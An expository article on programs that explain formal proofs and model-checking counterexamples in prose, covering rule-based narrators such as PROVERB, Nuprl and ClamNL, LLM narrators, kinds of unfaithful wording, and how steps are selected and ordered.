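# Explaining Proofs and Counterexamples in Natural Language: Lessons for Language-Model Narrators

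## Proofs, counterexamples and the programs that put them into words

Explaining formal results in natural language is a branch of text generation, the study of programs that write. The input is an exact object called the formal source, which may be a computer-checked proof, a logical formula, a table of numbers, or a record of how a machine reached a forbidden state. A program called a narrator explains it in ordinary prose for people who cannot read the source or don't have time to. Since the 1970s, researchers have mostly built rule-based narrators, which use hand-written templates, grammars and planning rules. Today anyone can also paste a formal source into a large language model (LLM) and ask for an explanation. A model used this way is an LLM narrator.

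A recent proof shows why people need explanations in words. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in the computer language Lean and has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, as Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the Lean project's count, Mathlib has nearly two million lines, and it is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built over years. A day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the right theorem and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

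No paper accompanied the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the unreleased written version at 60,000 pages. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of code, still some 1,500 pages at fifty lines per page. As Torres points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), people can learn from these checks that the proof is valid, but not how its argument works. Nearly everyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true will depend on somebody's account of the proof.

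Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write one of the first long accounts, a guide that ran to 164 pages by November 21 and 265 pages by the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein acknowledges this and labels the guide a working draft. Without that label, a reader could finish the guide believing they had followed a complete proof.

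### What narrators start from

A formal proof is a list of statements in which every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a rule fixed in advance. Take a lift whose controller has one rule: if the doors are closed and the lift is not overloaded, the motor runs. In symbols this is closed ∧ ¬overloaded → runs, where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". Suppose the doors are closed and the load is normal. Here is a formal proof that the motor runs:

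1. closed ∧ ¬overloaded → runs (assumption)
2. closed (assumption)
3. ¬overloaded (assumption)
4. closed ∧ ¬overloaded (from 2 and 3)
5. runs (from 1 and 4)

This style of proof is called natural deduction. Each logical word has its own rules, which resemble the steps people take when they argue. Line 4 uses the rule for joining two facts with "and", and line 5 uses the rule for applying an "if" statement.

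Many automatic provers instead use resolution, which has a single inference rule and proves statements by contradiction. The prover first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must be true. The controller's rule becomes "not closed, or overloaded, or runs". The prover then adds the negation of the statement to be proved, "not runs". When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the prover merges the two clauses and drops that pair. Here, "closed" removes the first alternative, "not overloaded" removes the second and "not runs" removes the third. This leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction, so the motor must run.

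Computers do this very fast, but the "if" is gone, both conditions have flipped from positive to negative or the reverse, and the argument starts from something nobody believes. Huang (1994), in *Human Oriented Proof Presentation*, writes that even professional mathematicians find resolution proofs hard to follow. Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004), in *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*, attribute the difficulty of turning these proofs into coherent prose to the single rule. When every step has the same form, a narrator can't tell from the form which steps matter.

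A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formal proof written in it. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) gives a small example about two odd integers a and c. Its conclusion in Lean is `forall b : Int, even (a * b + b * c)`, which means that ab + bc is even for every integer b. Translating the code into English is called informalization, and the reverse is called formalization.

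A model checker supplies a different sort of formal source. It takes a description of a system with finitely many states and a property the system should have, then determines whether the property can fail. If the property can fail, the program returns a counterexample. The survey *Counterexamples in Model Checking* lists this ability among the method's major advantages over other formal methods. Engineers often write the properties in temporal logic, which adds words for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" means in every state from now on, and "eventually" means in some state, now or later. Some properties forbid a bad event, such as "always, if the motor runs, the doors are closed". Others require a good event, such as "always, if someone calls the lift, it eventually arrives".

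Give the lift a button that opens the doors, and a model checker might return this counterexample to the property about closed doors:

| State | Doors | Overloaded | Button | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | no | released | off |
| 1 | closed | no | released | running |
| 2 | closed | no | pressed | running |
| 3 | open | no | pressed | running |

A trace is a sequence of states like this one, with a value for every variable in each state. The property fails in state 3, but no state violates the controller's rule, because the rule specifies only when the motor must run, not when it must stop. Four states cannot show that an "eventually" property fails, because the lift might still arrive in the fifth. A counterexample to such a property must be infinite, and model checkers usually present it as a sequence of states that ends in a loop.

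### From a pipeline to a prompt

A rule-based narrator typically turns such a table into a paragraph in stages. *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999) follows the standard design, in which a content planner selects the information and a linguistic component chooses words and builds sentences. McDonald's *Source for Natural Language Generation* divides the work into more steps. The program selects information, decides whether to state each item or leave the reader to infer it, distributes the items to be stated into sentences, and then finds a wording that the grammar allows.

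For the lift trace, the content planner might drop the "Overloaded" column, which never changes, and keep the button press, the opening doors and the running motor. The sentence planner might combine these into one sentence with the doors as its subject. The last stage adds tense, articles and word order, producing "The doors opened while the motor was running, after someone pressed the button."

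The first of those stages can involve a lot of cutting. Holland-Minkley and colleagues worked with Nuprl, a proof assistant from Cornell University. In one of their examples, a short theorem about subtraction, the proof that a Nuprl user sees has eight steps, while the low-level proof underneath it has 674.

Grammar deserves its own stage for a different reason. McDonald observed in 1986 that if a program simply swaps each piece of the source for a phrase, it runs into trouble when one clause has to sit inside another, because the right form of the inner clause depends on what surrounds it. The separation also lets developers replace one part and keep the rest. Rubinoff's *Adapting MUMBLE* describes fitting a new sentence-producing component behind the content planner of an existing system, TEXT, after which sentence production became 60 times faster.

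An LLM narrator does all of this in one step. The formal source goes into the prompt with an instruction such as "explain this counterexample to an engineer", and the model generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time. The model still chooses the content, order and wording, but no separate plan records those choices. If a rule-based narrator leaves out the load, a developer can open the content plan and find the rule that dropped it, but with an LLM narrator the developer has to compare the source with the finished text. Asking the model for a plan first helps only if the text then follows the plan, which the procedure does not guarantee.

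There are good reasons to accept that drawback. Ranta, who builds rule-based narrators, repeats three common objections to them: their prose is rigid, they take a lot of work to build, and each formal language needs its own narrator. LLMs largely avoid these problems. Ranta replies that a formal language, unlike English, is a closed system with explicit rules, so a rule-based narrator can in principle cover every expression in it without losing precision. An LLM, he says, can hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the source.

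### Fifty years of narrators

Chester's EXPOUND (1976) translated natural deduction proofs into English. It worked out which steps depended on which, put them in a linear order and worded them with templates. To keep the text short, it left out certain kinds of low-level step wherever they occurred. In *Planning Argumentative Texts*, Huang classes this as direct translation, because the wording of each step was chosen locally. The Mizar project, which also began in the 1970s, tried to make the formal language itself look more like mathematical English, and later added automatic natural-language summaries to its publishing process.

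McDonald (1981) presented MUMBLE as a flexible system for producing language, with proofs as one of several possible inputs. An early version ran on natural deduction proofs, but Huang judged that the main purpose was to show that the architecture worked. Huang's own PROVERB (1994) planned the presentation of a whole proof before putting any of it into words.

In 1995 Coscoy, Kahn and Théry extracted text from the proofs of Coq, a proof assistant now named Rocq, because the machine-built proofs were too complex for people to understand. Cerna, De Lon and colleagues explain in *Integration of controlled natural language in formal mathematics systems* (2025) that a readable text would let users follow the argument themselves instead of relying on the machine. On large proofs, however, the generated text easily became unreadable. The Nuprl narrator of 1999 partly avoided this problem by starting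 from the larger steps that people write in Nuprl. By 2004, according to Alexoudi and colleagues, some systems could produce several versions of one proof at different levels of detail, whereas PROVERB and the Nuprl narrator had produced only one.

Ranta's Grammatical Framework, a language for writing grammars, continued the rule-based approach and can now express a single formal statement in English, French, German and Swedish. Ranta published the first version of Informath, the narrator built on it, in 2024. LLM narrators were spreading by then, and in 2026 Rubinstein had 265 pages on the Riemann proof two days after the proof's release. People found the output of rule-based narrators tedious even when it was right. They now worry that the prose of LLM narrators, though easy to read, may not match the source.

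### Four ways to distort one rule

Faithfulness is agreement between the text and its formal source. A text can be unfaithful in several ways, and the lift's rule can illustrate four of them because it has two conditions, one of which contains a negation.

| Version | Sentence | When the motor must run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | If the doors are closed and the lift is not overloaded, the motor runs. | Doors closed, load normal |
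| Omission | If the doors are closed, the motor runs. | Doors closed, any load |
| Polarity error | If the doors are closed and the lift is overloaded, the motor runs. | Doors closed, lift overloaded |
| Scope error | Unless the doors are closed and the lift is overloaded, the motor runs. | Every case except closed doors with an overload |
| Misplaced emphasis | The load controls the motor, which runs when the lift is not overloaded (and the doors are closed). | Doors closed, load normal |

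An omission leaves out something the reader needs and cannot recover from the text. A narrator could skip line 4 of the proof above without harm, since the reader can join lines 2 and 3 with an "and". But if it drops the load condition, the reader cannot reconstruct it. The claim also becomes stronger than the source, because the motor now has to run even when the lift is overloaded.

A polarity error states the opposite of the source. In an explanation of a proof or counterexample, dropping one "not" is enough to cause one. When the source is a table of numbers, a narrator can make the same error by describing a positive influence as negative.

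In a scope error, a negation, a quantifier such as "every", or a connective such as "and" attaches to the wrong part of the statement. The controller's rule negates only "overloaded". The distorted sentence, ¬(closed ∧ overloaded) → runs, negates the whole pair, so it requires the lift to run its motor whenever the doors are open. A quick comparison with the source might miss the error because both conditions and a negation are still there.

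Misplaced emphasis presents a minor item as the main one, or a symptom as the cause. Unlike the other errors in the table, it has the same entry in the last column as the correct version, so a program that compared only the logical content of the two sentences would miss the error. The right emphasis depends on what the reader is trying to find out. The rule alone doesn't determine it, because "and" treats both conditions alike. In the trace above, the doors change but the load never does, so if an explanation of the failure opens with the load, an engineer will start looking in the wrong place.

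### A faithful text about the wrong thing

All four distortions are mismatches between the text and its formal source. The source can also differ from what it describes. If a relay in the real lift sticks, so that the motor stays off with the doors closed and a normal load, then the correct sentence in the table is faithful to the source but false about the lift.

Mathematicians have a version of this problem. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what its author thinks. OpenAI, for example, announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and backed it with a Lean version. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does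 not correspond to the written one, so checking the code does not check the written argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had separately vetted the meaning of the formal statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

With a neural network the gap is usually wider. An engineer who doubts the lift's rule can look for it in the controller's program, but a network has no such line to find, only weights, often millions or billions of them. The narrator therefore often receives something an analyst has derived from the network, such as a short rule that imitates it or a table of estimated influences. Suppose a network decides on loans, and an analyst finds that the rule "approve if income is high and there is no earlier default" matches its decisions on 94 of 100 test applications. An LLM narrator could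 put that rule into English so accurately that translating it back into logic would give exactly the same rule, but the explanation would still be wrong about the network's decisions on the other six applications.

Some formal sources about networks are exact. A verification program can sometimes prove that no input within a given range will push a network's output past a limit. The proof covers the network in use only if real inputs stay inside that range and the program's model of the arithmetic matches the hardware. Rewording the explanation can't settle whether those conditions hold, and it won't help the six applicants in the loan example. To help them, someone has to test the rule against the network.

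## Deciding which proof steps to state and which to leave out

Every readable account of a formal proof leaves out most of the proof, but it should leave out only what the reader can do without. Huang's narrator PROVERB has explicit rules for deciding what to omit, and Huang's thesis opens with a theorem small enough to follow line by line.

The theorem is about groups, which are sets with an operation, written here as a dot, that combines two elements into one. The example uses only two facts about groups. There is a unit element e such that e · a = a for every a, and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹ such that a · a⁻¹ = e. According to the theorem, if a set S of elements from a group contains x · y⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y, then S also contains the inverse of each of its elements.

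### From seven resolution steps to five sentences

The resolution proof has seven steps. It starts from five clauses: the two facts about groups, the hypothesis about S, the assumption that some element a is in S, and the negated goal, which is that a⁻¹ is not in S. The first step merges the hypothesis with a second copy of itself and produces a clause with six alternatives. The step is valid, but a reader cannot tell what it is for.

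The second version is a 19-line natural deduction proof that argues forwards from the assumptions. Resolution steps and natural deduction steps don't correspond one to one, so the program that converts between them in effect proves the theorem again, using the first proof as a guide.

Most of the 19 lines are bookkeeping. In this version the hypothesis reads "if x is in S, y is in S and x · y⁻¹ = z, then z is in S". The proof takes six lines to conclude from this that e is in S. It replaces x with a, then y with a, then z with e. It joins "a is in S" to itself with "and", joins the result to "a · a⁻¹ = e", and then applies the hypothesis.

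Huang's third version collapses the six lines into one: e is in S by the hypothesis, because a is in S and a · a⁻¹ = e. Huang calls this the assertion level. A typical step at this level applies an assertion, which is a definition, a theorem or some other earlier result. The proof now has ten lines. The nine missing lines are six replacements of a variable and three uses of "and".

The last version, paraphrased here, is in English: Take a in S. By the definition of an inverse, a · a⁻¹ = e. By hypothesis, e is in S. By the definition of the unit element, e · a⁻¹ = a⁻¹. By hypothesis again, a⁻¹ is in S.

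| Version | Length | What disappeared on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 7 steps from 5 clauses | |
| Natural deduction | 19 lines | The argument by contradiction |
| Assertion level | 10 lines | 6 replacements of a variable, 3 uses of "and" |
| English | 5 sentences | The formulas of 2 definitions and the hypothesis, which the text now only names, and 2 closing lines that extend the result from a to all of S |

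The six replacements contain the one idea in the proof, even though they look like the safest thing to cut. That idea is to use the hypothesis twice, first with a for both x and y, then with e for x and a for y. Neither choice appears in the English, but a reader can work them out because the sentence before each use displays the product to which the hypothesis applies. If the narrator had also cut those two equations, "e is in S" would have appeared without a reason.

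Huang (1994), in *PROVERB*, describes how the program finds the lines to collapse. It starts at the conclusion and, for each line, collects the definitions and theorems used to derive it. It then checks whether one of them would give the line in a single step from other lines in the same derivation. If so, it removes the lines in between. This check requires a stock of ready-made steps for each definition. For example, the definition of a subset supplies the step "if a is in U and U is a subset of F, then a is in F".

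Neatly written natural deduction proofs shrink to about a third of their size this way. Proofs found by machine shrink the most, because they often contain detours and repetitions. One went from 134 lines to 16, eleven of which apply a definition or theorem. PROVERB turned those 16 lines into 15 sentences. The method does badly on proofs that are mostly by contradiction. Most lines in such a proof derive only the contradiction, so there are few meaningful intermediate results.

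### Marking each reason and method

A line in the shortened proof still contains more than a sentence needs. Besides its conclusion, it has a method, which is the definition or theorem applied, and one or more reasons, which are the earlier lines it relies on. PROVERB nearly always states the conclusion. It decides about the method and each reason separately and attaches a mark to each, as in this example from Huang:

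| Part of the step | Content | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | a is an element of F | |
| Reason | a is an element of U | explicit |
| Reason | U is a subset of F | omit |
| Method | definition of a subset | omit |

The result is "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F." A third mark, "implicit", is for reasons that the wording hints at elsewhere. For instance, the phrase "by the definition of unit element" reminds the reader that one of the elements is a unit element.

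PROVERB chooses how to mark each reason based on two kinds of distance. Textual distance is the number of statements since the narrator last mentioned the reason, a measure that Huang admits is ad hoc. Structural distance depends on which part of the proof the reason belongs to. A fact from the current subproof, or from the one immediately around it, is close. The final result of a subproof that has just ended is also close, but its intermediate results are distant.

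| | Mentioned recently | Not mentioned recently |
|---|---|---|
| Structurally close | Omit | Hint if possible, otherwise state |
| Structurally distant | Hint if possible, otherwise omit | State |

PROVERB treats the theorem's own hypotheses specially. If the proof begins by repeating them, PROVERB may omit one the first time it is needed, even some way into the text. If the proof does not repeat them, PROVERB counts them as distant in both senses and states them.

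How explicitly PROVERB cites the method behind a step, such as a definition or theorem, depends on the reader's background. In a proof about groups, it treats basic set theory as known and omits the definition of a subset, but it names or hints at definitions and theorems of group theory. It reduces steps of elementary logic to "thus" or "therefore", except for those that shape the whole argument, such as a split into cases. It always announces these because they help the reader follow the proof's structure.

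These rules track what the reader has just seen, but not which reason matters most. The 15-sentence proof, for example, proves that a group F and a subgroup U (a group inside F) have the same unit element, partly by showing that each unit element solves the equation u · X = u. By PROVERB's definition of a solution, each of these two claims needs four facts: F has the right kind of operation, u is in F, the proposed solution is in F, and the equation holds.

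PROVERB gives one reason each time. The subgroup's unit element is a solution "since" the equation holds for it, which is what a mathematician would write. The group's unit element is a solution "since" u is in F, a background condition that would be true even if the equation failed. In both sentences, PROVERB kept the fact that had gone unmentioned longest. In the second case, the equation had appeared two sentences earlier, so PROVERB's rules excluded it. The reader can easily recover the equation, but the sentence presents a minor reason as the main one.

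### When the reader can recover a missing premise

The sentence about a, U and F is harmless if the text has already established that U is a subset of F, because the reader needs one more fact and that is the only one that fits.

Suppose instead that nothing in the text connects U with F. A careful reader will guess that U is a subset of F, but can't tell whether this was assumed, proved or overlooked. The guess could also be wrong, since a might be in F for a reason unrelated to the rest of U. In an explanation of a proof, this is an omission even though every statement is true.

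An omission does more harm when it removes a condition on the result. Suppose a proof splits into two cases, and U is a subset of F only in the first. Within that case, the narrator can say "a is an element of F" without qualification. If the narrator later repeats the sentence in a summary without mentioning the case, the claim becomes stronger than the one in the source.

Whether readers can recover an omitted step also depends on what they already know. PROVERB has no model of its reader beyond the assumption that people proving things about groups know set theory. For a first-year student who has just learned the definition of a subset, "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F" can leave out a step the student needs, and the student may not know what to look up.

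### Logically small steps can be hard

There is a more basic objection to PROVERB's approach, which is that the logical size of a step doesn't measure the effort of following it. PROVERB counts one application of one definition as one step. The definition of a subset gives it three such steps:

- If a is in U and U is a subset of F, then a is in F.
- If a is not in F and U is a subset of F, then a is not in U.
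- If a is in U and a is not in F, then U is not a subset of F.

Huang's program derives the second and third from the first, and any of them can justify a single line. Most readers will accept the first at once. The other two are harder because they require reasoning backwards from something that is not the case, especially if the narrator has left out a premise. Theorems with many conditions cause similar trouble, because applying one may be a single step in the shortened proof but require the reader to find and check five separate facts.

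Textbook authors vary the logical size of their steps. They skip elementary steps that the logic strictly requires and slow down where the argument gets complicated. A narrator that imitated them would have to expand some steps as well as cut others, whereas PROVERB's procedure only shortens. The narrator might break a difficult use of a theorem back into its parts while combining a series of inequalities into one chain.

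Huang acknowledged that PROVERB's output was still tedious compared with a textbook proof, and attributed this largely to the input, which did not record which steps were crucial and which were details. Two later narrators were designed to get that information from other sources.

### Starting from steps that a person wrote

The Nuprl narrator bases its steps on the tactics that people used to write the proofs. A tactic is a command that carries out a large inference by combining many small ones. Holland-Minkley and colleagues suspected that a tactic corresponds roughly to one step of human reasoning. If so, a narrator would not need to reconstruct such steps from the small inferences.

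Nine people, some of them experts in Nuprl and some who had never seen it, produced 52 English translations of 14 Nuprl proofs about whole numbers. The researchers then matched the formal steps with the English sentences. Of 280 matches, 64% paired one step with one sentence, and the share rises to 91% when counting matches of one step with two sentences or two steps with one. Only four matches, about 1%, were steps that people left out.

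That is good evidence that one tactic is about the right amount for one sentence, but weaker evidence about which steps readers can do without. The task was to translate the proofs, which didn't encourage anyone to leave steps out, and the proofs came from a library whose developers wrote it to be readable.

The narrator still has to recognize steps that deserve only a few words. Holland-Minkley and colleagues note that people disagree about what is trivial, so they treat a step as trivial if the person writing the proof finished it with Auto, a tactic that runs a simple automatic search. Nuprl users usually call Auto when they consider the rest of an argument obvious.

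The paper's sample text shows how this can mislead. The theorem is about subtraction that stops at zero, so that 3 minus 5 gives 0. It states that subtracting b and then c, where c is a natural number, gives the same result as subtracting b + c. The formal proof later splits into two cases, −c ≤ 0 and 0 < −c. The person closed the first case with Auto, so the text describes it as trivial. The text then gives several sentences of algebra for the second.

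But a natural number is never negative, so the second case cannot occur. The text skims over the only possible case and uses its space on the impossible one. It also omits the assertion that c = 0, which the formal proof uses to finish the impossible case. A reader who remembers from the opening sentence that c is a natural number can work this out with some effort. Holland-Minkley and colleagues judged all 37 of their generated texts accurate and readable, so their evaluation did not detect the problem.

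When two cases have similar proofs, people write "the second case is symmetric" instead of repeating the argument. Before the narrator does this, the proof assistant Nuprl reruns the reasoning from the first case on the second. If the rerun succeeds, the first argument is guaranteed to cover the second case, so the narrator can leave the second argument out. Because a rerun is slow, the program tries it only when the two cases begin with the same few tactics. This quick check misses some genuine analogies, but the only effect is a longer text. Even when the rerun succeeds, the symmetry may not be obvious to a reader.

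### Keeping the mathematically interesting steps

ClamNL, the narrator that Alexoudi and colleagues describe, selects which proof steps to state based on the subject matter. It works from proof plans, which are high-level outlines of proofs, and all of its proofs use induction. An inductive proof typically shows that a statement holds for zero (the base case), and then that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1 (the step case). Because the proofs share this structure, the developers could list in advance what a mathematician would want to see.

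In ClamNL, the interesting parts of a proof are the theorem, the kind of induction, the variable it applies to, and what each case assumes and concludes. ClamNL leaves out axioms, low-level methods, and rewriting steps that don't change a formula. Some steps are only partly interesting. For example, each new goal comes with a full list of the assumptions in force, but only new assumptions are worth reporting. However, ClamNL does print the axioms the proof used in a table at the end, for readers who get stuck.

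ClamNL can also vary how much detail a proof includes. If a proof relies on another theorem, the program can cite that theorem and leave out its proof. For x + y = y + x, it produces an outline, an intermediate proof that stops where a known theorem completes the argument, and a detailed proof. Readers of the intermediate proof have to take the cited theorem on trust, but they know which theorem it is and can ask for the detailed proof.

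A small group of Clam experts and non-experts tried the output. Most thought each version had the right amount of detail for its level, although some would have cut more. There were too few participants for statistics, and they gave only opinions, so the trial can't show whether anyone misunderstood a proof because of a missing step. ClamNL also uses a fixed list of what counts as interesting, and the list is tied to induction. Most of it wouldn't help with Huang's theorem about S, which involves no induction.

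### What an LLM leaves out of 1,242 steps

An LLM narrator has a list of required content only if somebody supplies one. Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, measured the effect of such a list. Their system translates Lean proofs into English by combining an LLM with templates like those used by rule-based narrators.

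Lean proofs, like Nuprl proofs, can consist of tactics. For each tactic, the system extracts the command, along with the assumptions and goal before and after it. It then selects a hand-written template. If the tactic uses library theorems to rewrite the goal, the template is "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]." OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini fills in the bracketed slots. Other templates cover rewriting an assumption or rewriting with facts from the proof itself.

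To fill the first slot, the model needs the content of the theorems, which Lean code refers to by labels such as `Nat.add_comm`. The researchers therefore built a premise library with an English description of every definition and theorem in Lean and Mathlib. An LLM wrote the descriptions in advance, starting with the parts of the library that depend on nothing else so that later descriptions could draw on earlier ones. Once the individual steps are in English, a further stage merges them into a continuous proof.

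To test the system, Hattrori and colleagues translated 17 proofs from a university calculus textbook into Lean by hand and added 21 supporting results, for a total of 1,242 steps. The system explained each step with both the templates and the library, with each one alone, and with neither.

The first author, who has a degree in applied mathematics, rated all the explanations alone. Each explanation received one label, based on the first problem found in this order: leftover Lean code, false content (misinformation), missing information, and superfluous content. An explanation with none of these problems was labeled correct.

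| Condition | Correct | Misinformation | Insufficient information | Unnecessary mention | Untranslated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89.05% | 5.15% | 1.50% | 3.87% | 0.40% |
| Templates only | 83.09% | 8.05% | 4.51% | 3.46% | 0.89% |
| Library only | 53.95% | 2.50% | 18.80% | 24.40% | 0.40% |
| Neither | 53.22% | 3.54% | 18.44% | 24.48% | 0.32% |

The templates account for most of the improvement. Adding the library to the templates raised the share of correct explanations by six points, but adding the library alone made no statistically significant difference. With neither aid, the model left out something necessary in 229 steps and added nothing false. With both, the number of such steps fell to about 19.

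About a quarter of the freely written explanations contained something superfluous, so the model was padding some steps while leaving gaps in others. Hattrori and colleagues already ask for all necessary information in precise terms in their published prompt, and they include worked examples. In this experiment, giving the model a sentence with slots to fill worked much better than asking for completeness.

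The number of steps with misinformation, however, rose from 44 with neither aid to 64 with both, and to 100 with templates alone. A better system could produce more false explanations because its explanations are more detailed. For example, when a step rewrites a + b using the facts a = r + r and b = s + s, a model can say "We rewrite the goal" with almost no risk of being wrong. The template requires the model to name the facts it used, the old goal and the new goal, and it can get any of the three wrong.

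Hattrori and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Without templates, the model wrote less about specific variables, assumptions and earlier theorems, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. This fits the numbers, but confirming it would require a count of errors per statement, and the table gives only errors per step. The drop from 100 false explanations to 64 when the library was provided along with the templates also supports this explanation, since the model could copy a description of a theorem instead of working out from the label what the theorem was.

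The order of the checks also affects the table. An explanation that was both false and incomplete was counted as misinformation, so the column for insufficient information undercounts omissions in all four conditions. The order can't explain the rise in misinformation, because only the check for leftover code came before the misinformation check, and leftover code stayed below 1% in every condition.

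A score that counted only false statements would rank these four systems badly. The library-only version would come first, with 31 false explanations, although barely half of its output was correct. The full system would come third, although it produced by far the most correct explanations. Tuning an LLM narrator to such a score would reward vagueness, since a narrator that wrote "the proof continues" after every step would rank above all four.

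The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come from a single rater, who also helped build the system, and from a small model released in April 2025. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and may leave out much less. But the score is flawed whatever the model, because a vaguer text always gives a checker less to object to.

The remedy is to check both that each statement in the text is true of the source and that the text includes everything the reader needs from the source. The second check requires a list of what the reader needs. For single Lean steps, the slots in the templates are that list, and a checker can go through them one by one. But someone has to write the templates first. Hattrori and colleagues found it extremely time-consuming to identify everything a tactic can do and prepare examples for each use. People have always made much the same complaint about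 rule-based narrators.

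## Putting the steps of a proof in order

Once a narrator has chosen which steps of a proof to state, it has to put them in order. A formal proof is a tree, with the theorem at the root and branches leading to the reasons for each statement, or a graph if several statements share a reason. A text has to present these steps one after another. The reasons for a statement have to come before it, but otherwise, as Holland-Minkley and colleagues note, the order is almost arbitrary.

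Here is a small proof about three real numbers. The last column gives its shape in the notation of an example by Huang.

| | Statement | Follows from | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = a² | given | P(a,b) |
| 2 | b = (−a)² | 1 | Q(a,b) |
| 3 | c is negative | given | S(c) |
| 4 | b is greater than c | 1 and 3 | R(b,c) |
| 5 | b = (−a)², and b is greater than c | 2 and 4 | Q(a,b) ∧ R(b,c) |

Statement 5 has to come last, but the other four can come in five different orders: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124 and 3142. A proof checker would accept all five, but some read better than others, and in a longer proof the order also affects which step looks like the main one.

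### How PROVERB chooses what comes next

PROVERB is based on the idea that people plan the broad outline of an explanation but choose each step more spontaneously, by moving on to something related. The program therefore has top-down operators, which divide a proof into parts, and bottom-up operators, which pick the next step. It always tries the top-down operators first.

Twelve of the top-down operators are schemas for proofs of a particular shape. One of them handles proofs by cases, which establish that F or G holds, show that Q follows from either one, and conclude Q. The operator works as follows:

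1. If the text has not yet established "F or G", present the proof of it.
2. Announce the first case, assuming F.
3. Present the proof of Q from F.
4. Announce the second case, assuming G.
5. Present the proof of Q from G.
6. Mark Q as told.

In steps 1, 3 and 5, PROVERB runs the whole planner again on the smaller proof, so a case can contain cases of its own.

A narrator following this schema might prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n by writing: "Every whole number is even or odd. First, assume that n is even. Then n(n + 1) is even. Next, assume that n is odd. Then n + 1 is even, so n(n + 1) is even." If this is part of a longer proof, the reader doesn't find out what the cases are meant to prove until the end of the first one. PROVERB has a second version of the schema that begins by naming Q and announcing the split. A style setting for the whole text determines which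 version it uses, regardless of whether a reader could guess the goal.

When no top-down operator applies, PROVERB chooses the next statement to derive using its local focus, the statement it has just presented. It gives priority to the candidate that shares the most objects with the focus. Huang's reason is that people who have just proved something about certain objects tend to stay with them before turning to new ones.

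In the table above, suppose the text has already mentioned that c is negative and has just stated that b = a². The objects in focus are a and b. PROVERB could go on to statement 2, about a and b, or statement 4, about b and c. It chooses statement 2 because of the larger overlap with the objects in focus and because statement 4 would bring c back in. The text then runs: "b is the square of a. It is therefore also the square of −a. Since c is negative, b is greater than c." If statements 2 and 4 were swapped, the text would leave a and then return to it.

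This makes the proof read smoothly, but overlap doesn't indicate importance. PROVERB would make the same choice even if statement 2 were a side remark and statement 4 were the point of the proof.

PROVERB also orders whole branches, putting shorter ones before longer ones. Huang takes the argument for this from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. A writer who starts on one branch has to remember to come back for the other, and has to remember for less time if the shorter branch comes first.

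The argument is weaker for someone reading a proof, because the reader has to remember the first branch's result until the second branch ends and the proof combines the two results. If a two-sentence branch comes before a twenty-sentence branch, the reader has to remember its result for twenty sentences, rather than two in the opposite order. The rule also puts the longest branch right before the conclusion, where a reader may mistake it for the most important part of the proof even if it is routine algebra.

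### Text that follows a proof term

The program that Coscoy, Kahn and Théry wrote for Coq in 1995 started from proof terms. Coq stores a finished proof as a proof term, which is an expression much like a small computer program. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and using the implication means applying the function. Suppose we assume A (labeled h), "A implies B" (labeled f) and "B implies C" (labeled g). The proof of C is then the term g(f(h)).

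Sacerdoti Coen (2006), in *Explanation in Natural Language of λ̄µµ̃-Terms*, applies simple translation rules to this proof. They take their inspiration from Coscoy's later thesis and are not the 1995 program's own rules. With the labels changed, the result is roughly this:

1. Suppose A (h), A implies B (f), and B implies C (g).
2. Consider h; we proved A (h′).
3. Consider f; we proved that A implies B (f′).
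4. By f′ and h′ we proved B (k).
5. Consider g; we proved that B implies C (g′).
6. By g′ and k.

Only lines 4 and 6 contain an inference. Lines 2, 3 and 5 present assumptions from line 1 as if they were proved, and give each a second label. The line that completes the proof is the shortest, and it leaves out the conclusion. No earlier line identifies C as the goal. These problems are a nuisance in a proof with two inferences, and they would make the important steps hard to find in a proof with two hundred.

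A few more rules would remove the repeated assumptions, but Sacerdoti Coen kept the rules simple so that people could compare the text with the term by eye. The direction of the argument is a harder problem. A person can argue forwards, from A to B and from B to C. They can also argue backwards, saying that to prove C it is enough to prove B, that to prove B it is enough to prove A, and that A is an assumption. Both arguments produce the term g(f(h)), so the term alone doesn't show which one the author used. Sacerdoti Coen solves this by storing proofs in a richer notation that records the direction.

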